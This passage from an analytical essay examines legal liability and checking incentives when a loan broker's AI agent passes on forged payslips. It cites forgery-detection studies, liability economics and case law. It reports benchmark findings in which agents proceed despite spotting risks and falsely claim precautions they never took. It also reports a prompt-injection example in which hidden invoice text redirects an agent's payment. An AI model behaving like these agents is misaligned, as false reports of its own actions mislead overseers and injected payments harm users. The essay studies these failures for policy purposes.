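| Search of paper files | 1 hour | 60 seconds | 0.015 |
| Search of paper files | 1 hour | 1 day | 0.89 |

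If the reference time is 60 seconds, a five-minute phone call scores so low that the broker would hardly count as able to know what the employer would have told it. An hour spent searching the filing cabinets scores almost as well as the database if the reference time is a day. A lender and a broker would each propose the reference time that suited them, and a judge could not use the formula to choose between them.

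A related problem is that Perrier's formula counts speed towards knowledge, though speed should not matter once a company has the answer. Perrier's simulation compares two imaginary companies searching 62 documents, one by keyword and one with modern AI tools, and sets the threshold for knowledge at 0.7. On one task the keyword search found everything it needed, without error, in 5.9 simulated seconds. It scored 0.63, so the company did not count as knowing the answer it had found. Perrier calls the simulation a toy model, but the problem comes from the formula.

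The formula also leaves out the result of the check. In another of Perrier's examples, a manufacturer's reliable monitoring system reports that a medical device is failing too often, and Perrier takes this to give a low score to the proposition that the device is safe. But the score depends only on time and error, so a fast and accurate system should score highly whether it finds the device safe or unsafe, and a court would need to know the result as well as the score.

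### What a log can prove

The most basic objection to all these proposals is that being able to know something is different from knowing it. A person who owns an encyclopaedia does not know everything in it. The law already has constructive knowledge for people who should have looked, and treating an unread log as actual knowledge would erase the distinction where it matters most, in crimes that carry prison sentences. Diamantis could reply that a company has no awareness, so its "knowledge" is always a legal construction. That is true, but under the existing rules at least one person had the information and could have stopped. Nobody in Variant B had that chance after the agent recorded the mismatch. A better place to look for fault is the earlier decision about what the agent should do with mismatches, which somebody did have a chance to make.

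Logs also contain many weak warnings. Suppose the agent's check is wrong for 5% of forged payslips and 5% of genuine ones. If 100 of 10,000 monthly applications contain a forged payslip, the agent would correctly flag 95 forgeries and wrongly flag 495 genuine payslips, so only about one flag in six would be right. Even a manager who read the whole log would not have believed that any particular flagged payslip was probably forged, so it would be odd to attribute that belief to the company because nobody read the log. The manager could still use the flags to choose which 590 files to check again.

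Some agents attach a confidence level to each warning. Perrier points out that this figure can be trusted only if the system is calibrated, meaning that warnings marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. The broker would have to test this, and a small test leaves much uncertainty about the error rate. If the check made errors on 5% of 200 test payslips, the statistical bound that Perrier uses would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true error rate was below about 14%. With 2,000 payslips, the bound falls to about 8%. If a broker never tested its warnings, it could not safely dismiss them as noise, and a lender could not safely present them as near-certain.

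Hindsight makes a single entry look more important than it was. After the loss, the lender's lawyer searches the log for one customer's name and finds the line about the tax figures, which was previously one line among hundreds. A court can correct for this by checking how many other entries from the same period were equally serious and how many turned out to involve forgery. The lender's case would be strong if nine in ten entries of that type had led to confirmed frauds and somebody at the broker knew it, but weak if the broker's staff had investigated 50 of them and found that 49 were payroll errors.

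An agent's written reasoning needs more caution than the result of a fixed calculation. If a program subtracts tax from gross pay and records that the answer differs from net pay, anybody can verify the result. A language model may instead write, for example, "the figures look inconsistent, but the customer has confirmed the salary, so I will proceed". The lender's lawyer would argue that the agent chose at that moment to accept the risk. Perrier notes that it is often unclear whether such reasoning contributes to a model's decision or is only a by-product. The agent might therefore have submitted the application whatever it had written.

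Experts could test whether the mismatch affected the agent's decision by running the agent repeatedly on the same application, with the tax figures corrected in half the runs. If it submitted the form just as often either way, the mismatch probably had little effect. The written explanation would then be weaker evidence of why the agent acted, but it would still be evidence of what the broker could have read. A manager who saw the words "these payslips look forged" on a screen would have been on notice, whether or not those words influenced what the agent did next.

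## How well forged inputs can be detected, and at what cost

A legal duty to check payslips helps the lender only if some reasonable check would have exposed the forgery. The broker can inspect the document, check that its contents are consistent, ask the employer or bank named as its issuer, or look for a digital signature. Some of these checks miss most forgeries, and others reject many genuine documents.

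Good figures on the growth of AI-made forgeries are scarce. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recorded cases of document forgery rose by 15.9% between 2019 and 2023. That is under 4% a year, but the period mostly predates today's image generators. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites Federal Trade Commission figures of about $16 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025, including $3.5 billion from imposter scams. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of forged identity documents, cites a report that the FBI put 2025 losses to AI scams at hundreds of millions of dollars. None of these figures measures the share of loan applications that contain a forgery, so the broker's 1% remains an assumption.

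### Inspecting the document

Forensic software looks for traces that image generators and editors leave. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested six detectors on photographs of 545 genuine documents, such as receipts and tickets, and on AI-generated versions of them. They adjusted each detector so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine documents. The detectors then caught between 5% and 59% of the fakes. A detector at the bottom of that range does no better than flagging one document in twenty at random.

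On a larger benchmark, where guessing would score 50%, the best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2%. The hardest fakes were edited images of documents that began as electronic files. None of the nine scored above about 51% on those, which is a problem for a broker whose customers download their payslips from a payroll website. A detector that Fu and colleagues trained on documents averaged 85.3%, but scored only 66% and 50% on the two sets of edited electronic documents.

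Software detects forgeries better when it can compare a file with genuine ones from the same issuer. In a small test, the system in *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) caught every simple forgery and flagged no genuine files. Without information about the issuer, the same system at the same setting also flagged every genuine file. A broker might get enough samples from a large payroll company, but probably not from every café and building firm that employs its customers.

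People are not reliable either. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 members of the public a mixture of real and AI-generated evidence photographs, including receipts, and gave the same images to four general-purpose AI models. The people were right 64.8% of the time and called about half of the real receipts fake. The AI models never called a real image fake, but they caught only 5.9% of the images from the most convincing generator. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

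The US Department of Homeland Security has tested products that check identity documents, using Maryland and California IDs and fakes that its investigators' laboratory helped supply. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that six of the seven products in the 2025 test accepted too many fakes, rejected too many genuine IDs, or did both. The seventh product appears to be from Microblink, which says it was the only vendor to meet every threshold.

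| Checker | Items | Fakes caught | Genuine items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six forensic detectors (Fu and colleagues) | Photographed documents | 5–59% | 5%, by design |
| Members of the public (Tan and colleagues) | Receipts | 71% | 51% |
| Four AI models (Tan and colleagues) | All evidence photographs | 44% on average | 0% |
| Best ID product (Microblink) | Identity documents | 99.1% | 3.15% |
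| Strictest ID product (Biometric Update) | Identity documents | Under 90% | Over 97% |

The product in the last row rejected almost everyone but still accepted more than one fake in ten, so a high rejection rate does not guarantee security. In an earlier test, the department found that performance varied with the state that issued the ID and the phone that photographed it. It advised buyers to choose products with error rates below 10%, and that advice is now part of a federal standard, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The department withheld the detailed figures, but an official quoted in Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* called the error rates "quite large". The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), written for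 a certification programme, identifies bad lighting and poor cameras as further difficulties.

Computer time is a minor cost by comparison. *DocShield* (2026), a model that explains why it suspects a forgery, takes about 35 seconds per high-resolution image. At that rate, 10,000 payslips a month would take roughly 97 hours of processing, which the broker could spread over several machines.

### Why rare forgeries produce mostly false alarms

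When the check behind the agent's log is wrong 5% of the time, about one flag in six is right. A payslip checker as accurate as the best ID product in the table would do a little better. It would catch about 99 of the month's 100 forgeries but also flag 3.15% of the 9,900 honest applications, or about 312. Roughly one in four of its 411 flags would be right.

The checker makes few mistakes, but honest applications outnumber forgeries by 99 to one, so it flags more honest applications than forged ones. Where forgeries are common, a flag is much more likely to be correct. If 30 of the 40 applications from the suspect source in Variant C were forged, the checker would probably catch all 30 and flag none of the ten honest ones.

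If the broker called the employer only about flagged applications, it would make 411 calls a month instead of 10,000 and miss about one forgery. With the best of the six forensic detectors, it would make about 554 calls and miss 41 forgeries.

### Testing whether the contents agree

A consistency check compares the facts in a document rather than examining how it looks. Gross pay minus deductions should equal net pay, and an account number should be the same on every page. Ordinary programs can apply such rules. *Generation of Programmatic Rules* uses language models to write them as code, which experts can read and correct before staff rely on the results. A broker could show that code to a court, but would find a detector's score much harder to explain.

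Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to the loan example, *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* They hired three people with experience of underwriting or loan processing to review packages of bank statements, payslips and tax forms, for $25 or $30 each. AI tools had changed the applicant's identity in every file, but the reviewers did not know that. They gave a reason that pointed to a real alteration in only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%).

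Reviewers caught 14 forged files, all because identifying numbers did not match. Nobody found a forgery from its appearance, and some reviewers objected to shaded backgrounds that were also in the genuine statements. They noticed 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, but only 5 of the 78 that contradicted another file in the package. Comparing dozens of files with one another is tedious for a person and easy for software, so a broker could gain most from automating that comparison.

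The study is small, and the company behind it, Scam.ai, develops fraud-detection products. The study included no genuine files, so it cannot show how often the reviewers would have suspected an honest applicant. Honest applicants have inconsistent papers too, because they move house or hold several accounts. The study also left the amounts unchanged, so it provides little evidence about impossible tax figures like those in Variant B.

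An AI model can also hide an inconsistency by misreading the document. *CARLAR Influence* (2026) found that models reading cheques sometimes reported the amount in figures and the amount in words as equal when they differed. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) found that some models altered the price of an item, or invented a tax charge, to make a receipt's total add up. If the broker's agent did this in Variant B, its log would contain no mismatch. The broker could reduce the risk by having the model extract each figure separately and using an ordinary program for the arithmetic, but the model could still misread a figure.

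### Asking the source

Checking an input with someone is only as reliable as the person who answers. A broker should look up the employer's phone number independently instead of taking it from the payslip. A register entry proves that a company exists, but not that the customer works there. The hardest tasks in *SEA* include accomplices who confirm the false story when an agent tries to check it. Agents may also have nobody independent to ask. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which tested agents on email and chat, notes that the agents could often confirm identities only through the same platforms an impostor might have compromised.

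Ren and colleagues recommend independent confirmation when a decision depends on where a document came from, but they did not test it. There is a sound argument for calling the employer, but no detection or false-alarm rate to compare with those in the table.

### Digital signatures and payment mandates

A digital signature is a code attached to a file that only the holder of a secret key could have generated for it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Content Credentials, an open standard from the group C2PA, use signatures to record the origin and edits of an image or document. Tan and colleagues recommend them alongside human review and AI screening.

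If an employer signed its payslips, the broker could detect a changed salary at once. But a missing signature proves little as long as many genuine payslips have none. A valid signature doesn't prove that the contents are true either, since a dishonest employer can sign a payslip with an invented salary. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) separates three questions: who sent a message, whether its claims are true, and whether anyone has permitted the action it requests. A signature shows who sent the message.

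Visa and Mastercard both have schemes that let AI agents pay on a user's behalf. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) points out that the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets agents start transactions, so a misread document can now lead directly to a loss of money. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A mandate protects a user whose agent overspends, and it helps a merchant whose customer later denies placing an order. It would not protect a lender who receives a loan application with forged documents, because the forger really did authorise the application.

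Proof of identity has a similar limit. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) lists twenty kinds of fraud against agents that spend money, and in six of them the other party is who it claims to be but may, for example, charge too much. A separate program that enforces the limits of an agent's authority can still prevent some losses. In *APort Vault* (2026), models acting alone made 111 forbidden transfers in 1,441 multi-turn tests, and none in 1,234 tests when such a program checked their transfers. A broker could use the same design to block any application until a record of the employer's confirmation arrives.

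### Whether agents question what they receive

It would be cheaper if the agent itself noticed something wrong and stopped, but an early anecdote is not encouraging. The *Wall Street Journal* let an AI agent called Claudius run an office vending machine, with a second agent as its chief executive. According to the newspaper's account in To Vima, a journalist produced a fake company document and fake board minutes suspending for-profit sales, and the chief executive agent eventually accepted them.

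For *ScamWorld*, a much larger test, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. Agents completed the payment or other harmful step in 11% to 35% of tasks, depending on which of six models they used. In 220 of the 492 failures (45%), the agent had mentioned a specific risk before it went ahead, much like the broker's agent in Variant B. Agents that voiced a concern and proceeded usually gave the user's request as their reason.

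When Wu and colleagues asked models whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scams. A broker might therefore do better to ask a model whether the payslips look forged before giving them to the agent that submits the application. But the 97% would not apply to a flawless forgery, because every scam site in the test was designed to show a warning sign. Adding a sentence to the task telling the agent to check for scams cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points in three of the models. It also reduced task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. If the broker's agent reacted in the same way, about 300 honest applications a month would fail.

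*SEA* tested agents with false stories instead of websites. An AI attacker posed as someone the user might trust and gradually asked for more money or information. In Chinese, the attacks succeeded in 16.9% of tasks against GPT-6 and in 84.3% against the weakest model. He and colleagues did not test GPT-6 in English, where success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. Every model checked fewer than a third of the claims it could have checked.

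Some agents also claimed to have taken precautions when they had not. One said it had called the police without using any tool that could do so. Safety instructions cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%. On GLM-5, they cut it from 61.8% to 36.9%, but the model's false claims about its own actions rose from 187 to 221. A note in the broker's file that the agent "confirmed salary with employer" is therefore weak evidence of care unless a separate record shows the call.

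The choice of model makes a large difference. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) includes 26 payment tasks with traps such as inflated quotes. GPT-6.1 Sol passed all 26, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 25, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed seven, and the weakest model passed two. A broker that picks a weaker model to save money may lose most of this protection.

In all three benchmarks, the deceiver is an outsider and the agent's job is to protect its user. The broker's agent would have to doubt its own user. Agents in *ScamWorld* tended to treat the user's request as permission, which suggests that they would find it harder to doubt a user than an outsider, though *ScamWorld* did not test this. Agents can also be too suspicious. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents rightly refused a manipulative email, but neither seriously considered that the request might be genuine.

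### What checking costs honest customers

If the broker phones the applicant's employer about each of the 411 applications it flags every month, and an answer takes three days, 312 honest customers will be delayed by a total of 936 days a month. A three-day delay could matter more than the broker's fee to someone about to miss a deadline on a house purchase.

Some honest customers are refused because a check confuses them with somebody else. *ProfileFoundry* (2026) cites the American case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, in which a credit bureau had matched customers to a government list of terrorists and criminals by name alone. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez as a result. Dividing the work between several agents can cause similar mistakes. In an example from *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), a customer has the same name as a politically exposed person (someone whose public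 position calls for extra scrutiny) but a different date of birth and nationality. If one agent fails to pass on those differences, the next escalates the case unnecessarily.

Other people are turned away before the check because they lack something the system requires. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an automated credit service that required a working mobile number and an email address. About one applicant in nine had only one of them and could not be approved, however creditworthy they were. At the broker, that rate would exclude 1,100 honest customers a month to try to stop 100 forgeries. Accepting only payslips from known payroll companies would exclude a different group, including many people who work for small firms, are paid in cash or have recently arrived from abroad.

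Source checks also reduce customers' privacy. If a broker calls the payroll office, the employer learns that an employee is trying to borrow money. Checking the customer's bank account avoids that, but a few months of transactions can reveal medical bills, union dues and church donations, when the broker only needed to know the salary.

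## Whether each standard makes deployers check more or less

The broker pays for every check it runs, but most of the money a check saves belongs to lenders. Making the broker liable for the forgeries it lets through can give it a reason to check anyway. But if it is liable only for forgeries it knew about, checking can also create liability, because a check may reveal a forgery that the staff then fail to stop.

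### One broker under five standards

In this example, the broker receives its usual 10,000 applications a month, including 100 forgeries that would each cost a lender $20,000 if they got through. An automated check costs $3 per application. It flags 80 of the forgeries and 198 honest applications, so staff review 278 flags at $50 each. The automated checks cost $30,000 and the reviews cost $13,900, for a total of $43,900. Staff mistakenly let four of the flagged forgeries through, so the broker stops 76 forgeries and 24 reach lenders.

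These figures are illustrative, and the check is much more accurate than the forensic detectors that Fu and colleagues tested. The table also assumes that lenders sue over every loss and win whenever the law favours them.

| Standard | Broker's cost without checking | Broker's cost with checking | Forgeries that reach lenders if the broker takes the cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent only | $0 | $43,900 | 100 |
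| Actual knowledge only, if an ignored flag counts as knowledge | $0 | $123,900 | 100 |
| Knowledge or wilful blindness, if staff already suspect 30 applications | $360,000 | Up to $1,590 to check those 30, before any mistakes | At least 82 |
| Negligence | $1.6 million | $123,900 | 24 |
| Strict liability | $2 million | $523,900 | 24 |

On the intent-only standard, the broker never pays for a forgery it did not want to succeed, so the check is pure expense.

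A rule limited to actual knowledge is even less favourable to a broker that checks. A broker that doesn't check knows of no forgeries and owes nothing, while one that does may have to pay $80,000 for the four forgeries that its staff let through. That assumes a court would treat an ignored flag as knowledge, which is harsh, since only 80 of the 278 flags (29%) are right and a reviewer who clears a file usually believes it is genuine. Even if the court disagreed, checking would still cost the broker $43,900.

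The wilful blindness row needs an extra assumption, because the doctrine applies only where somebody already has a suspicion. Suppose the staff believe that 30 particular applications are probably forged, and 18 are. If they deliberately avoid checking and send all 30, the broker risks paying for 18 loans, or $360,000. Checking all 30 and having a person review each one costs at most $1,590. Checking is still far cheaper if the reviewer wrongly clears one forgery and the broker has to pay $20,000 for it. But the broker has no similar reason to check the other 9,970 applications, which contain 82 forgeries worth $1.64 million. It even has a reason not to compare applications for patterns, because doing so would lead staff to suspect more of them.

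Under negligence, a broker that runs no check pays for the 80 forgeries the check would have caught. If it runs the check, it pays for the four that its reviewers carelessly let through, and lenders bear the loss on the 20 the check missed. Under strict liability, running the check cuts the number of loans the broker pays for from 100 to 24.

Many lenders do not sue, and some who do cannot prove their case. Let *p* be the chance that the broker ends up paying for a loss for which it is legally liable. Under negligence, its expected cost is $1,600,000 × *p* without checking and $43,900 + $80,000 × *p* with it. Checking is cheaper when $1,520,000 × *p* exceeds $43,900, or when *p* is above about 2.9%. Under strict liability, the expected cost is $2,000,000 × *p* without checking and $43,900 + $480,000 × *p* with it. The check stops the same 76 forgeries, so the difference is again $1,520,000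 × *p* and the threshold is the same.

The 3% threshold depends heavily on how common forgeries are. With 10 forgeries a month instead of 100, the same check would catch 8, wrongly flag about 200 honest applications, and cost about $40,400. After allowing for reviewers' mistakes, it would save lenders roughly $152,000, so checking would be worthwhile for the broker only if its chance of having to pay were at least 27%. Under intent-only or actual-knowledge liability, no value of *p* makes checking worthwhile.

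### Liability and the value of finding out

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) aims to minimise the sum of precaution costs and expected accident losses. In one example, an accident causes a loss of 100. The chance of an accident is 15% if the injurer takes no care, 10% with moderate care costing 3, and 8% with high care costing 6. The totals are 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent more accidents. Injurers who face no liability take no care, because care costs money without benefiting them. Strictly liable injurers bear the whole total, so they choose moderate care.

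The loan broker and its lenders bear a combined cost of $2 million without checking and $523,900 with it. The strict liability row has the same two figures, so a strictly liable broker makes the choice that is best for everyone combined. Negligence leads to the same choice if courts set the standard of care correctly.

Courts may set the standard of care wrongly, however. Shavell points out that judges struggle to assess technical decisions inside a firm and may overlook some for lack of evidence. A court can easily see whether the broker ran a check, but it may never learn that an engineer made the check less sensitive to reduce the number of flags. Under negligence, the broker has little reason to take care over decisions that a court will not examine, but under strict liability it pays for any harm they cause.

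Economists have also studied how people decide whether to become informed. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises two articles from 1992 on injurers without insurance. Both found that strict liability leads people to acquire the right amount of information about the risks they create, but they differed over negligence. Kaplow and Shavell thought that a negligence rule encourages people to acquire too much information, because anyone who meets the standard of care escapes liability. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, concluded that the result depends on the details of the rule, including whether a court can blame somebody for staying uninformed as well as for taking too little care.

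In the loan example, checking saves the broker and lenders together $1,476,100, and under the negligence row it saves the broker the same amount. If a court made a broker that did not check pay for all 100 forgeries, including the 20 that no check would have caught, checking would save the broker $1,876,100. The broker might then spend up to $400,000 a month more on checks than they were worth, and pass the cost to its customers. Requiring the lender to prove that the missing check would have caught the forgery removes this incentive to overspend.

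In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, insurance can make it better to stay ignorant of a risk, even under strict liability. Somebody who investigates may discover that the risk is worse than expected and then face higher premiums or more expensive precautions, while somebody who stays ignorant can insure at the average price. A broker might therefore avoid testing its agent for fear that a poor result would raise its premium. The model assumes that information is free and that courts never make mistakes, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also cite evidence that insurance weakens the incentive liability creates in practice. Outside directors of American companies had to pay from their own pockets in only thirteen cases in twenty-five years. They add that insurers usually renew policies annually and can charge more after a bad year, which restores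 some of that incentive.

The broker may also have reasons other than liability to check. Shavell explains that firms take care without any threat of a lawsuit if their customers can see how risky each firm is, and that commercial customers who buy repeatedly often can. A lender that receives hundreds of applications from the broker will notice how many loans go bad. Forgeries cost lenders an average of $200 per application if the broker doesn't check and $48 if it does, while checking costs the broker only $4.39. Lenders who understood this would pay a little more to deal with a broker that checks, or drop one that doesn't. Liability matters more for victims such as a landlord who sees one forged reference in ten years, because they have no such influence.

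### When looking creates the evidence

Shavell notices a "perversity" in how negligence treats research. A firm that starts investigating a safer product may produce evidence that later persuades a court it had a chance to make one. The broker's log could have the same effect. Without a log, a lender may find it hard to show that the payslips were suspicious, but a log gives the lender a dated record of a warning.

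Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, develops this problem for crimes by a company's own employees, restating an argument from *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Strict liability for such crimes ought to encourage American companies to monitor their staff, but monitoring also makes the authorities more likely to find out about the crimes. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the company's expected fine is $100,000. If monitoring and reporting raise that chance to 50%, the expected fine rises to $500,000, and the company is better off not monitoring unless doing so also prevents a lot of crime.

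How far Arlen's argument applies to the broker depends on whether frauds come to light without the broker's help. A lender knows when a borrower has stopped paying and can then ring the employer named on the payslip, so the broker can hide little by staying silent. The argument is stronger in Variant D, where an employee's forgeries may stay secret for years if the borrowers keep up their repayments.

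Even for customers' forgeries, a log could make it easier for lenders to win. In the extreme case, a broker that checks would be certain to pay for every forgery for which it is liable, because its records would prove the lenders' case. Under negligence it would still pay $123,900, so checking would be cheaper as long as a broker without records had more than about an 8% chance of paying. Under strict liability the threshold would rise to about 26%. The fear of creating evidence can therefore outweigh the benefit of checking only if a broker without records usually avoids paying.

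### Two early online services

In the 1990s, American courts created something close to a penalty for checking. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024) describes two libel cases against companies that hosted other people's writing. In the first, *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court compared CompuServe to a newsstand. CompuServe had no editorial control over the publication, so it was liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory statements.

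CompuServe's competitor Prodigy advertised itself as a family service. Its software screened messages for offensive language, and its Board Leaders could delete posts that broke its guidelines. When someone accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board, the brokerage sued Prodigy. Prodigy said it could not read all of the 60,000 messages posted each day. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge nonetheless ruled that Prodigy was a publisher, and therefore liable as if it had written the posts. The judge relied on Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control".

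According to EFF, a digital rights group, the ruling meant that Prodigy could avoid liability only by giving up all moderation. The judge had anticipated this objection and rejected it, reasoning that customers who wanted a moderated service would pay enough to cover the extra legal risk. Lenders might pay for a careful broker for the same reason, but the market argument has the same weakness in both cases, since the people harmed by a libel are often not customers.

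Congress sided with the critics in 1996 by enacting Section 230 of the Communications Act. Legislators wrote in their official report that one purpose was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*. One part of the section protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Another prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

The episode is good evidence of how lawmakers expected companies to respond but weak evidence of how they did, because *Stratton Oakmont* was a single trial court's decision and Congress displaced it within a year. The aftermath also illustrates the opposite danger, that a rule protecting services that check can also protect services that ignore complaints. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Kenneth Zeran received threatening calls after an unknown user advertised offensive T-shirts with Zeran's telephone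 number. Zeran told America Online, which removed the advertisement, but another soon appeared. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company even after it had notice.

A loan broker could try to use Section 230 itself, arguing that its customer supplied the false salary. The argument is untested on such facts and looks weak. Brannon and Holmes explain that the section does not protect a company for content it helped develop, and the broker's agent writes the application. Section 230 also does not block federal prosecutions.

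### Patents, bank reports and a laboratory game

Patent law gives engineers a reason not to read patents. An American company that infringes a patent owes damages even if it had never heard of the patent, but a judge can increase them up to threefold, usually for wilful infringement, which generally requires knowledge of the patent. In a 2003 report on patents and innovation, the FTC recorded that some participants in its hearings avoided competitors' patents for fear of triple damages. This evidence is only testimony, and engineers may also avoid patents because they are tedious. Still, it suggests that strict liability does not always lead people to investigate if the law adds a large penalty for knowing what they would find. A rule that made the loan broker pay for every forgery, and three times over for those it had flagged, could also discourage checking.

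Banks have the opposite problem. They must report transactions they suspect involve crime, and regulators can fine them heavily for missing one, while an unnecessary report costs them little. In a model by the economist Előd Takáts, if the fines are too high, banks report so many harmless transactions that investigators cannot pick out the useful reports. A broker that feared liability for every ignored flag could similarly protect itself by sending all 278 flags to lenders without reviewing them. This would save the broker $13,900, but the lenders would have to find the 80 forgeries, and 198 honest customers would come under suspicion.

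Experiments suggest that people choose ignorance even when the law gives them no reason to. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, a player could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When players saw these amounts, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, players knew their own payoffs but not whether the $6 option would help or hurt the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not. A 2023 review by Linh Vu and colleagues of such experiments, with more than 6,000 participants in total, found that about 40% avoided the information and that generosity fell by about 16 percentage points as a result.

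Avoiding the truth may also reduce the consequences. Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber added an observer who could punish the player, and observers punished harm done in chosen ignorance less than the same harm done knowingly. These are small games between individuals, whereas a broker's managers also answer to shareholders and lawyers. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a deployer will check just because checking is easy.

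### Who pays when a payment goes wrong

Britain's reimbursement rule for victims of payment scams is a large real-world example of liability without fault. It took effect in October 2024, with an initial limit of £85,000. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. This liability gives banks a reason to check payments, and Parliament also gave them time to do so by allowing them to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. The rule's effect on fraud is hard to isolate because many banks were already reimbursing some victims under a voluntary code.

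Splitting the cost weakens the incentive to check but doesn't necessarily remove it. If the loan broker had to pay half of every loss, the check would save it $760,000 a month instead of $1.52 million. The check would be worth running if the broker had more than about a 6% chance of having to pay its half.

RUSI, a British security think tank, argues in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2 December 2026) that payment rules fit AI agents badly. In its hypothetical example, a very small business lets an AI agent pay invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

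The business might get a refund in two ways. First, banks must refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but a customer can consent in advance, and a bank could argue that the business consented when it gave the agent its job. Second, the scheme for victims of deception covers businesses this small, but it describes a fraudster who manipulates or deceives "a consumer", and here the fraudster manipulated software. RUSI suggests that much may depend on what the business agreed to. Permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details is narrower than permission to choose whom to pay.

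Neither route makes the agent's deployer pay. If the bank bears the loss, it will check agents' payments more closely, and if the business bears it, the business will give its agent less freedom. The deployer could perhaps prevent the fraud most cheaply, by stopping the agent from taking new bank details from an invoice, but it has no financial reason to do so unless the bank or the business can recover the money from it. The payslip lender cannot use the scheme because it is not a consumer, charity or very small business.

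### What Cox changes

*Cox* required intent, which moved the law on users' copyright infringement from the table's knowledge row to its intent-only row. A provider that investigates its users no longer becomes liable merely because of what it learns. *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox. v. Sony Means* (Batliner and Wilson, 2026) advises technology companies that investigating may even help them, because Cox's warnings and suspensions were evidence that it did not want people to infringe.

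The provider also has less reason to investigate. Before the decision, an internet company could avoid liability by following a set of steps known as a safe harbour. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that, to qualify under a 1998 statute, the company had to adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers. Some services also had to remove infringing material when a copyright owner notified them. Justice Sotomayor warned that companies now have little reason to follow these steps, because they face no realistic prospect of the liability the safe harbour covers. The majority answered that the statute only creates defences and never obliged anyone to act.

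It is still unclear whether companies will actually do less. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could investigate this and make some of the safe harbour's conditions compulsory if it dislikes what it finds.

### Ways to make checking pay

A safe harbour could protect a broker that runs a reasonable check and acts on the results. Under a rule based on knowledge, it would remove the $80,000 liability for the four flagged forgeries that staff let through. The broker would then pay $43,900 if it checked and nothing if it didn't, so it would still have no financial reason to check. Sotomayor's warning applies here too, because a safe harbour works only if there is liability for it to protect against. Under a negligence rule with a safe harbour, the broker would pay $43,900 if it checked and $1.6 million if it didn't.

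The protection should depend on acting on the check's results as well as running it. Otherwise, a broker could run the check, ignore all 278 flags and claim immunity. The copyright statute's requirement to "reasonably implement" a policy served this purpose, and Cox lost its safe harbour for the period in dispute because its policy was inadequate.

A safe harbour can also discourage improvement. Suppose a better check would cost another $60,000 a month and stop ten more forgeries, saving lenders $200,000. A strictly liable broker would buy it, but a broker already inside the safe harbour would gain nothing from it. The safe harbour's conditions would need regular revision, especially once forgers had learned to pass the approved check. Even so, a small broker that cannot guess what a court would call reasonable may value a clear list of conditions more than lenders would value stopping the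 last few forgeries.

If every broker must log what its agent notices, a careful broker no longer produces more evidence against itself than a careless one. The duty has to specify what the logs contain, because a broker told only to "keep logs" could set its agent to record the time of each submission and nothing about mismatched tax figures. Logs alone also do little under a rule that requires actual knowledge, because the broker can keep them without reading them. They are more useful under negligence, where a lender can use them to show what a reasonable broker would have seen. Logging also reduces the privacy of honest customers, whose payslips and supposed discrepancies would be kept in the broker's files.

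Arlen's main remedy for crimes inside a company is to give the company credit for reporting them. The company remains liable, but its punishment falls substantially if it monitors its staff, reports what it finds and cooperates. The reduction has to be large enough to outweigh the greater chance of punishment that reporting brings. In the example of the $1 million fine, where that chance rises from 10% to 50%, a company gains by reporting only if the fine falls below $200,000.

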